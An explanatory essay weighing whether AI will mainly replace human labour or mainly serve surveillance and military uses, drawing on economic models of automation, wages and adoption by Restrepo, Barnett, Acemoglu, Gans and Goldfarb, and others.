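# Whether AI will mainly replace workers or mainly serve surveillance and military purposes

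## What it means to ask what AI is mainly for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of computing techniques for tasks that otherwise require human perception, language or judgement, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Most current systems learn to do these tasks by finding patterns in large amounts of data, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. Hospitals, banks, schools, call centres, police forces and armies all use AI.

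People who study AI disagree about whether its main use is replacing workers or serving surveillance and military purposes. Some focus on how much paid work machines will take over in offices and factories, while others focus on policing, border control and war. They dispute the facts, but they also mean different things by "main", and it helps to separate these two disagreements before weighing the evidence.

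### Many uses, four yardsticks

Many economists regard AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which powers kettles, hospital ventilators and electric fences. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) identifies three features of such technologies: many industries use them as an input, they have room for technical improvement, and each improvement makes research more productive in the industries that use them. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025), concludes that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, appears to have all three.

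The main purpose of AI, like that of electricity, depends on what one counts. There are at least four things one might count.

One measure is how much buyers spend on AI for each purpose. Spending is easy to add up, but public contracts come with two very different figures. Obligated funds are what a government has legally committed. Potential contract value is the most it could spend if it took up every option in the contract. If a family signs for a £10,000 kitchen, with options on a bathroom and a loft that would bring the bill to £60,000, it has obligated £10,000, and a headline giving the larger figure would overstate the commitment sixfold.

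Another yardstick is volume of use, measured in people, hours or requests. It counts a request for a soup recipe the same as a request for a list of suspects. Gravity of effects accounts for the difference by including how much good or harm each use does, to how many people, and whether anyone can undo it. This requires a moral judgement, because there is no common unit for a lost career and a wrongful arrest. The last yardstick is influence over development, meaning whose demands, money and data shape the systems that companies build next. It is the hardest to observe, because it requires a guess about what companies would have built for other customers.

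An invented town shows how much the measures can disagree. The council pays £2 million a year for AI that drafts letters, sorts benefit claims and answers the telephone, and staff and residents use it 50,000 times a week. The police pay £40,000 a year for software that compares faces on street cameras with a list of wanted people, and officers act on a match about ten times a week. The council's system accounts for 98 per cent of the town's spending on AI, but the police system may well have graver effects. One false match puts an innocent person in a cell for a weekend, and some residents stop going to demonstrations because they expect the police to identify them. The supplier may also use the street footage to improve a product that it sells to shops, so even this small contract can influence what shops are able to buy. The ranking by volume depends on what counts as a use. The council's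 system handles far more requests than the police act on matches, but if the cameras scan 30,000 passers-by a day and each scan counts, the police system is used more.

The categories overlap. If face-matching software lets the police do without two officers who used to watch the screens, it is both a surveillance tool and a replacement for labour. An army that buys AI to process its payroll is a military buyer, but the use is clerical. The shares of AI assigned to each purpose therefore need not add up to 100 per cent, and counting by buyer can give a different answer from counting by function.

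### Terms for work

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A receptionist at a doctor's surgery, for example, greets patients, books appointments, answers the telephone, files letters and calms people who have waited too long.

Labour substitution is the use of a machine for tasks that an employer would otherwise pay people to do. An online booking page at the surgery is one case. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) give office software and welding robots as further examples. They distinguish labour substitution from tools that make workers better at a task they keep, and from technologies that create new tasks for people.

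A complement is a technology that raises the value of a worker's remaining tasks instead of taking them over. In testimony to the US Senate, Acemoglu (2023) described an electrician who diagnoses rare faults using an AI tool that draws on records of similar cases. But helping a worker does not guarantee higher pay. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a better drill speeds up only drilling, and if customers want a limited amount of drilling, the people who do it may earn less. For this reason, they object to calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting".

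Displacement is the loss of jobs, or of openings for new workers, that results from labour substitution. It can happen without a dismissal, as when one of the surgery's two receptionists retires and the manager never advertises the post. Some researchers use the word only for the net result. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) uses it to mean the fall in demand for labour that remains after subtracting any increase due to higher productivity, so a surgery that saved on reception and hired a nurse might have no displacement in this sense.

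The link between lost tasks and lost earnings was strong in earlier waves of automation. Across 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, Acemoglu and colleagues found that the loss of 10 per cent of a group's tasks to automation went with a 12 per cent fall in relative wages and an 8.2 per cent fall in hours worked per person, while an extra 10 per cent of new tasks went with an 8.5 per cent rise in relative wages and a 26 per cent rise in hours. These data show that the balance of lost and new tasks can matter a great deal, but they end before generative AI and so don't show what that balance will be this time.

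AI exposure is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI could handle two of a receptionist's five tasks, the job's exposure is 40 per cent. Researchers define exposure differently, which is one reason their totals differ. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) counts a task only if AI can cut the time it takes by at least half, at equal quality. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) measures the share of a task's content that current systems could perform, and gives a second number for how unevenly exposure is spread across the job.

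The second number, the variance, can distinguish between jobs with the same average exposure. Suppose two clerks each have five equal tasks and an average exposure of 80 per cent. For one clerk, AI could do four tasks completely and the fifth not at all, a variance of 0.16, and she can move her hours to the fifth. For the other, AI could do 80 per cent of every task, a variance of zero, and he has no obvious task to move his hours to. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* classes roles like his, with high and even exposure, as "Displacement roles". The label still describes only a possibility. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), exposure measures cannot by themselves establish whether a firm will adopt the technology or whether a worker will lose a job.

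A wage premium, which economists call a rent, is pay above what a worker could earn in their next best job. A train driver who earns £30 an hour, and whose best alternative pays £22, has a premium of £8 an hour. An employer can gain from removing this premium as well as from getting the work done faster.

### Terms for watching and fighting

Surveillance is the systematic collection and analysis of data about people to identify, predict or influence what they do. A supermarket does this in a mild form when it records purchases on a loyalty card and sends each shopper the coupons most likely to bring them back. Workplace monitoring is surveillance of workers by their employer, as when a warehouse logs the seconds between parcel scans. The practice is much older than computers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2022) recall in *Power and Progress* that Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a circular building with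 a guard at its centre that he proposed in 1791, began as his brother Samuel's plan for organising factories.

Decision support is military or police software that sorts information and proposes actions for a person to approve or reject. In a police control room, it might rank emergency calls and suggest which car to send, leaving the dispatcher to decide. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone would qualify if a soldier launched it towards an area and its software then chose a vehicle there and attacked it. The distinction can blur in practice, because a person who approves every proposal within seconds may be exercising little judgement.

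### Why economists class AI both ways

In a 2023 lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*, the economist Martin Beraja described the good, the bad and the ugly of AI. The good is that AI is data-intensive, so governments can encourage innovation by giving firms access to data. The bad is that it automates work, which can displace workers. The ugly is that it enables surveillance, which governments can use for repression. *Harms of AI* (Acemoglu, 2023) likewise covers automation, monitoring and the health of democracy in a single essay.

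AI fits both classifications because it lowers the cost of sorting information and predicting from it. This leads employers to automate sorting that they used to pay clerks to do. It also leads to surveillance on a scale that earlier governments could not afford, such as reading every message or watching every camera.

Beraja also had evidence that surveillance and commercial uses of AI are connected. Face-recognition software improves with video of many faces from many angles, and Chinese police forces collect such video and hire AI firms to analyse it. He and his colleagues matched 7,837 face-recognition firms to a database of nearly three million government contracts and found 10,677 AI contracts from public security bodies. They then compared firms whose first police contract came from a place with many advanced cameras with those whose first came from a place with few. The data-rich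 contracts led to about two additional commercial products over three years.

These were roughly one in 280 government contracts, but they affected what private customers could buy, so they count for more when measured by influence than by number. The finding covers one country and one branch of AI. Better firms may also have won the better contracts, and Beraja's controls for age, size and earlier output reduce this concern but don't remove it. His view of automation was milder than his heading suggests. He thought the case for slowing automation was weaker for AI than for robots, because AI would probably affect lawyers, journalists and software developers, who are less financially vulnerable than factory workers.

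### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest AI systems now do much of the intellectual work that people do at a computer, at or near the level of an expert. They work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the system plans the steps, searches the web, writes and runs code, and checks the results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Programmers felt the change early. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) writes that coding agents began to get his daily problems right most of the time in November 2025. Judgement and taste lag behind, and Mollick (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that he was not testing physical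 work, dealings with other people or most whole jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's tasks, the leading models met 65 per cent of the standards it sets for employees, and did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model yet met the employee standard. However, the evaluation group METR has found that the length of the tasks models can finish keeps growing.

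### Four accounts and the facts that divide them

On the replacement account, AI will mainly do work that employers now pay people to do. On the assistance account, it will mostly complement workers, changing jobs far more often than it removes them. On the security account, AI will mainly be used for surveillance and war, though supporters differ over which of the two comes first. On the joint account, replacing workers and controlling people advance together because the same systems and interests lie behind both.

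Some of these can be true at once. The replacement account could be right about money and the security account about gravity. Where they do conflict, they part on questions of fact:

- Does a firm earn more by replacing workers or by giving them better tools, and how often does a wage premium tip the choice?
- Have employers cut jobs, or stopped hiring beginners, because of AI or for other reasons?
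- How soon will organisations rebuild their work around AI? Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, argue that most still use it to speed up tasks inside workflows from before AI, and that the largest disruption will come with the rebuilding.
- How widely do governments and employers watch people with AI, and does the watching change what people do?
- Do armed forces use AI mostly for office work, for decision support or in autonomous weapons, and who can set limits on them?
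- How do spending and everyday use divide between civilian and security purposes?
- Do police and military buyers steer commercial AI, as Beraja found in Chinese face recognition, or do they mostly adapt products that companies built for offices?

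## The case that AI will mainly replace human labour

The case begins with how much employers spend on workers. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The company measures its market by workers' total earnings, which it estimates at around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*). Mechanize is starting with office work, because manual work also needs robots. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*, its method is to build simulated workplaces that cover everything people do at their jobs, including long tasks with no clear measure of success.

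Few other uses of AI could have a market that large. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from about 2023, puts world defence spending at around $2 trillion a year, a thirtieth of the wage bill. Military budgets have grown since, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

AI companies could not collect the whole $60 trillion wage bill. An employer gains nothing by replacing a worker with a machine at the same price, and competition between suppliers pushes the price down towards the cost of running the system. If AI did all the world's present work for a tenth of what workers are paid, employers would pay $6 trillion. That is three times defence spending, most of which goes on soldiers, fuel and equipment rather than AI.

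While at Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that the most valuable work to automate is the work the economy pays most for, which is ordinary work. Leaders of AI companies often expect the greatest value to come from scientific research, but employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A 1 per cent increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6 per cent, which is probably five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in research.

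### Whether competition makes it unavoidable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that nobody will be able to forbid full automation, because it outperforms AI that only assists workers. For example, a company can give a cleaner a better vacuum or build a robot that replaces the cleaner. The cleaner can still be in only one room at a time, but a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They expect AI to assist workers while its abilities are limited. After that, they think firms that use AI to fully replace workers will outcompete the others, and any country that refuses to do so will fall behind.

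They also point to inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on opposite sides of the Atlantic, found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Such cases are good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely stops a technology, but weaker evidence about what happens when a whole society refuses.

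The founders discuss several technologies that societies have refused or tried to restrict. They attribute the limits on nuclear power to the availability of substitutes such as coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. The founders concede that human cloning is a real exception, but say it would take decades to pay off. They conclude that restriction fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

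AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies respond to powerful technologies, has looked at cases that do not fit this rule well. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and would cost perhaps a thousandth of that, yet climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented the research. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran such a trial until several vaccines had passed the usual tests. American safety rules raised the cost of building a nuclear plant tenfold. Companies then built fewer plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

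These examples show that societies can forgo enormous gains, including some that would have come quickly. But AI Impacts says it's unclear who would have collected the money from them. A cooler planet benefits everybody, so an oil company that paid for the cooling could not charge everyone who benefited. An employer that automates a job keeps the saving, at least until its competitors do the same. Automation is also harder to police. An inspector can recognise a half-built reactor, but may not be able to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. So the temptation is probably stronger for AI than in any of the three cases. Still, the founders' claim looks more plausible for a permanent ban than for a thirty-year one, since they accept that regulation can cause delay.

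Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that no example could ever refute Mechanize's rule, because its defenders can always say that a technology people held back wasn't decisive enough. Estimating a technology's advantage in advance would fix this problem, and AI would score highly. Drago's better argument is that AI that assists workers could become competitive the way renewable energy did, with governments subsidising it until it could compete with coal. He argues that there are more workers than employers, and that a product with more customers improves faster, but he admits that he cannot guarantee this outcome. Both sides have a commercial interest, since the Mechanize essay closes with an advertisement for software engineers and Drago co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users.

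### An economy in which machines can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen to output and pay if nobody stopped full automation. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work, including physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. It assumes that AGI arrives, so that each kind of work can be done with a finite amount of computing power, and that the world's computing power keeps growing without limit.

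People and computers can contribute to the same work. If an hour's worth of bookkeeping takes five units of computing, 20 hours of human work plus 100 units of computing produce 40 hours' worth of bookkeeping. AGI makes it possible to use computing for any task, but computing is scarce at any moment, so it still has to be divided among tasks.

The choice depends on whether the work is bottleneck or supplementary. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, in that output can't rise without limit unless the amount of this work, or the value of one more hour of it, does too. Restrepo's suggested examples include producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. He also lists policing and national security, so in his model much surveillance and military work is itself labour for machines to take over. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price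 soaring. He suggests hospitality, literature, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

His main result is that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. For example, if machines generate all the electricity and only people repair the grid, growing computing power lets the machines generate far more electricity while the number of repairers stays the same. An extra hour of repair then becomes far more valuable than another power station. At some point it is worth moving computing from generation to repair, however much computing repair takes. People may still repair the grid, but machines can do it too. Supplementary work can remain human because its value may never rise enough to justify the computing.

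After that point people no longer limit growth. Before AGI, people and machines multiply each other's output, as a driver and a lorry do, and a second lorry without a second driver delivers nothing. With AGI their contributions add up, like those of a driven lorry and a self-driving one. In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replicate everyone's work, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Take *A* as 1 and *H* as 100. With 100 units of computing, output is 200 and people earn half of it. With 900 units, output is 1,000 and they earn a tenth. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and they earn a hundredth, though their total pay is 100 in all three cases. From there, doubling the computing power very nearly doubles output, which is why growth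 ends up following computing. The share of income that goes to labour falls towards zero. Restrepo's title refers to this: if half of all people stopped working today the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes hardly anyone would notice.

How fast such an economy would grow depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Restrepo's model gives no dates, and his figures suggest that its end state may be far off. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and all the world's computers, using a 2023 estimate, at about 10²¹, which is equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. AI may well need less computing than a brain for the same work, but the world's computing capacity was still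 far from dwarfing that of eight billion people.

### The cap on pay

Pay stays above zero in this economy because computing remains scarce. A person who repairs the grid for a day frees some computing for another use, and an employer will pay up to the value of that computing but no more, because beyond that a machine would be cheaper. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of the computing needed to do it, or somebody would already have automated it.

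If a computer can do a bookkeeper's daily work for $60, and that cost halves every year, an employer will pay a human bookkeeper at most $60 a day now, $30 after one year, $15 after two and $7.50 after three. A bookkeeper who earned $200 a day before the computer could do the work takes a large pay cut at once. One in a poorer country who earns $45 a day keeps her pay at first, because she costs less than the computer, but her pay also has to fall within the year.

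How much this hurts workers depends on prices. If only bookkeeping gets cheaper, other prices stay the same and $7.50 buys an eighth of what $60 did. But in the long run Restrepo describes, machines do all the bottleneck work, so if all computing costs halve, the cost of making goods halves too, and $30 buys what $60 did. Measured in goods, the cap then settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero.

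The transition could still be rough. If computing power limits automation, machines take over gradually and total pay rises throughout. If computing is plentiful and only the algorithms are missing, firms adopt each breakthrough as soon as it comes. Workers who lose one task can move to others they know how to do, until a breakthrough automates the last of those tasks. Their pay then drops suddenly to the cost of doing the same work by computer.

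### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

Restrepo concludes that workers would earn at least as much in total as they did before AGI, though individual workers could still lose. To prove this, he imagines 1 per cent of the workforce moving to a zone without AGI and working as they did before. They would produce as much as they used to. If workers outside the zone earned less than that, moving people into it would raise the economy's output. In a competitive economy, every rearrangement that raises output has already happened, so total pay outside the zone must be at least as high as it was before AGI.

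Epoch AI published a much darker forecast in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to stay alive is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These odds are his own judgement, not the result of a calculation, but he does explain how wages could fall. In his account, AGI acts like an enormous increase in the supply of workers. Wages would hold steady if everything else that production needs grew at the same rate, but some things, such as land, cannot grow however much people invest.

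Barnett uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land, with weights on the last three that add up to one. If the weight on land is 0.1, doubling both labour and capital while land stays fixed lowers wages by about 7 per cent, and ten doublings, a thousandfold expansion, halve them. Better technology raises wages, and in this example a doubling of productivity over the same period would exactly cancel the halving. Barnett thinks innovation may well outpace the fall in wages for many years, but not forever, because even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wages could also crash early if AI systems multiply much faster than people can build factories and railways for them to use.

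Without AGI, starvation sets a floor under wages, because it shrinks the population and makes labour scarce again. AI systems remove that floor because they can supply labour using only energy and hardware. If data centres outbid farmers for land, food becomes more expensive while the cap on pay does not rise, and a day's wage may no longer buy a day's food.

The two forecasts differ on whether anything other than computing and human skill is scarce. Restrepo assumes that nothing else is, and he acknowledges that his proof fails without this assumption. People in the zone without AGI would need farmland and energy, and they would have to outbid the AGI economy for both. The price of the bookkeeper's bread would not halve along with the price of computing. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land. He shows that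 even if it did not, the combined income of workers and owners of other scarce resources would rise, though a worker who rents her home and owns no land might not share in the gain.

A common objection to forecasts like Barnett's is that people would still have something useful to do because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But as Barnett points out, the gain can be too small to live on.

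The founders of Mechanize accept that wages will probably collapse, and still regard full automation as desirable. Their emphasis has changed since April 2025, when Besiroglu said that wages would rise because people would become more valuable in the roles AI could not fill. That argument only holds while such roles exist. Six months later, in *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that people would live on investments and government payments instead of wages. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. Drago replies that in most oil states the people in power take the money and ordinary citizens get little, because the state doesn't depend on their work. The case that AI will replace workers doesn't depend on which side is right, but the severity of the effects depends heavily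 on it.

### Why past automation may be a poor guide

Machines have taken over tasks for centuries without ending work. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, observes that machines already do most things, from waking people up to harvesting the grain for their breakfast cereal. Average wages rose over the past two centuries, and mass unemployment did not become permanent. Barnett accepts all of this but argues that each earlier machine did particular tasks and left the rest to people, whereas AGI by definition could do every task, including any new ones the economy creates.

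Restrepo's model makes this answer more precise. As long as at least one bottleneck can't be automated, automating the others tends to make human work at that bottleneck more valuable. We would therefore expect two centuries of rising wages before AGI, whether or not it ever arrives. The present job market is also what we would expect in either case. *The economic singularity discussion paper and questions* (2026) forecasts a world without paid jobs, but acknowledges that the largest economies were close to full employment in mid-2026. History can't refute the replacement account, but it doesn't support the claim that machines will automate the last bottleneck either.

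That bottleneck might be checking AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so growth becomes limited by how much people can afford to check. For example, an accountancy firm whose software drafts a thousand audits a night still needs someone to take responsibility for them. Restrepo's assumptions exclude this limit in the long run because he counts checking as work that computing can do.

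Some goods, such as a concert by human musicians, may also need a person by definition. Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for any missing human touch, but Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild taste for human performance could keep labour's share of income high. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most ten units of satisfaction, and performances at most one. Once people have so many machine-made goods that doubling them adds almost nothing, they spend nearly all their income on concerts.

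Forethought nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. An evening at a concert takes time that people could spend on machine-made entertainment, which might be far better. Spending could also shift to other goods, including military equipment, because nations want more of it than their rivals have, however much they already own. If the largest force almost always won, military spending could take an ever larger share of an economy in which machines had already replaced most human labour.

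## The case that AI will mostly change jobs, not remove them

In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Economists who expect AI mostly to assist workers either doubt that this will happen or think it is decades away. Until then, people keep some tasks, and AI's effect on their jobs depends on how valuable those tasks become and whether new ones appear.

### Lost tasks and new tasks

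Restrepo developed much of this reasoning with Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. They distinguish two effects of technology on work. The displacement effect occurs when machines take over tasks, whether or not anyone loses a job. The reinstatement effect occurs when technology creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, which brings labour back into production.

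Suppose people do all 100 tasks in an industry, and machines take over 20 of them. If the industry then adds 25 new tasks for people, people do 105 of the 125 tasks. That is more than before, although their share has fallen to 84 per cent.

In his 2023 testimony to the US Senate, Acemoglu used Henry Ford's car factories as an example. Electrical machinery took over some manual and craft tasks, but the factories then needed people for design, planning, inspection and quality control. Automation was also rapid in the three decades after the Second World War, and wages rose for most groups because new tasks for workers kept pace with it. Acemoglu thinks this balance ended in the 1980s, as firms used digital technology mainly to automate. He attributes more than half, perhaps as much as three quarters, of the rise in American wage inequality since 1980 to automation.

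He doesn't think computers made this unavoidable, because they helped workers more in countries whose institutions encouraged it. Still, the American record gives mixed support to the view that AI will assist workers. New tasks made up for lost ones in the age of the assembly line, but much less so in the age of the computer, which AI resembles more closely.

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

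The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory describes work in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. He named it after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. David Autor applied the idea to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He argued that when a machine makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps that people still do become more valuable.

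*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed number of hours who can move time from an automated task to the others. Imas sets out the algebra in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

Suppose a house surveyor works six hours a day at three tasks: inspecting a house, pricing the repairs and writing the report. The quality of her work on each task equals the hours she spends on it. The value of the day's output is the product of the three qualities, because a careful inspection is worth little if the prices are wrong. She does best by spending two hours on each task, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 units of value.

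Now her firm rents software that prices repairs at quality 2, as well as she did. She spends three hours on each of the other two tasks, and output rises to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. In a job with *n* equal tasks, the first machine raises output if its quality is more than (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1) of the worker's old quality. That threshold is 50 per cent for two tasks, 44 per cent for three, as in her job, and 39 per cent for ten.

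If customers pay £20 per unit and each machine rents for £40 a day, the firm's accounts look like this:

| Who does what | Output | Revenue | Rent | Left for pay and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor does all three tasks | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | £160 | £0 | £160 |
| Software prices repairs | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 | £360 | £40 | £320 |
| Software also writes reports | 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 | £480 | £80 | £400 |
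| Robot of quality 2 inspects | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | £160 | £120 | £40 |
| Robot of quality 6 inspects | 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 | £480 | £120 | £360 |

The first machine doubles the money available for pay and profit. The surveyor's share depends on how hard other firms compete to hire her.

A robot that inspects houses at quality 2 would be a bad purchase, though software of the same quality was a good one for pricing. She now spends all six hours inspecting, so replacing her with that robot would cut output by two thirds. A robot of quality 6 matches her. The firm can then make £360 without her, or £400 minus her pay with her, so it will pay her at most £40 a day, which is the robot's rent. Restrepo describes the same cap on pay. She falls to it just after becoming more valuable to the firm than she has ever been. A reader who commented on Imas's essay gave office workers a similar warning, that they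 may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

Even before AI automates every task in a job, higher output per worker can eliminate jobs if customers don't want the extra output. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten and customers still want only ten a day in total, the firm needs one worker. It will employ more than the original ten only if the lower price increases sales more than tenfold.

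Jobs with few tasks are the most exposed to full replacement. A firm has much more reason to spend $10 million automating a task if it is the last one a worker does than if 19 others remain, because the firm saves the whole wage only when no human tasks are left. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers, of whom America has about 3 million, than about management consultants, because he says others handle the loading and logistics. Karen Levy, whose research *AI as Normal Technology* quotes, describes a much broader job. Drivers also inspect the lorry twice a day, keep the freight at the right temperature, make repairs, do paperwork and sometimes unload. If she is right, many drivers would still have work to do after lorries became self-driving, though they might not do it aboard the lorry.

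Pay also depends on which tasks a machine takes over. According to *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), automation raises the value of the remaining work when it removes the less expert tasks, and lowers that value when it removes the more expert ones. A surveyor whose software fills in forms becomes more of a specialist. If the software instead diagnoses damp from a photograph, people without her training can do the rest of the job, so she has many more competitors.

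Radiology is the usual real-world example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American hospitals now have too few radiologists, although the country has more than 500 approved AI imaging products. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, judge urgency, explain results and sign reports. The shortage shows that a machine can take over a central task without eliminating the job, but not how much AI helped radiologists, since an ageing population accounts for part of the demand.

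### Why adoption may take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for slow change. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. A better model changes little until somebody builds a product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. There is a separate limit on how fast each step can happen.

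One limit on replacing workers with AI is safety. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis. Such errors are hard to find before a system is in use, and they make hospitals and regulators cautious.

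The need for practice also limits how quickly AI can learn a job. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Much of what experienced employees know is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

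Reorganising work around a new technology is the slowest part of adopting it. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, and think more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

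One weakness in the comparison with electricity is that AI can help write the software and plan the changes needed for its own adoption, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. *AI is not normal technology* separately argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not mean they will continue to resemble those of earlier technologies.

### Acemoglu's estimate, then and now

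In 2024 Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise American productivity only slightly. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a total gain of about 0.55 per cent over a decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 per cent of tasks. These figures are consistent if automating a task cuts its cost by about 11 per cent, since 11 per cent of 5 per cent is 0.55 per cent. The forecast is only as reliable as its figures for the share of tasks automated and the saving on each. If AI took over half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 25 per cent.

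Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that very large gains would require "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near. He said current models could not read a room or connect ideas from distant fields. His point about connecting ideas looks weaker now that Anthropic's newest model has solved open problems in physics.

Acemoglu's opinion of the technology has changed more than his forecast. In a Washington Post interview that MIT News excerpted, he said that progress accelerated around the end of 2025 and that agents had become much better at coding. In October 2026 he wrote that current models undoubtedly have impressive capabilities, but that he suspects their training produces "distorted intelligence", which becomes more likely to fail as people demand more of it. Gans (2026), who collected the discussion in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replied that an AI system could be both distorted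 and superintelligent.

The low forecast now depends mostly on reliability and adoption, because AI can already do far more than 5 per cent of tasks in some form. Acemoglu cites speech recognition as a warning in his essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), translated by the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 per cent accuracy in 1997, yet consumers gained little from it for two decades, partly because of company takeovers and incompatible software.

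### Proposals for AI that helps workers

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026, quoted at length on the blog Conversable Economist) defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. It argues that AI is better suited to collaboration than to automation. A system that works alone must be nearly flawless, but a builder can benefit from a laser level that is just more accurate than judging by eye. This is a good reason to expect AI to assist workers before it replaces them, though it becomes weaker as AI makes fewer mistakes.

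Acemoglu thinks the main benefit of AI would come from letting people do work that was impossible before, rather than from helping them do familiar tasks faster. One of his examples is a tool that predicts which material pupils will struggle with, so that their teacher can prepare for it.

Under the proposals, governments would create demand for such tools. After a 2009 law paid American hospitals to adopt electronic records and penalised those that did not, the share that had them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all within a decade. Similar incentives could support AI for teachers or electricians' assistants. The three economists would also stop the American tax code from treating spending on machinery more generously than spending on training. Acemoglu's essay also proposes subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising and a market in which experts could sell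 data about their work.

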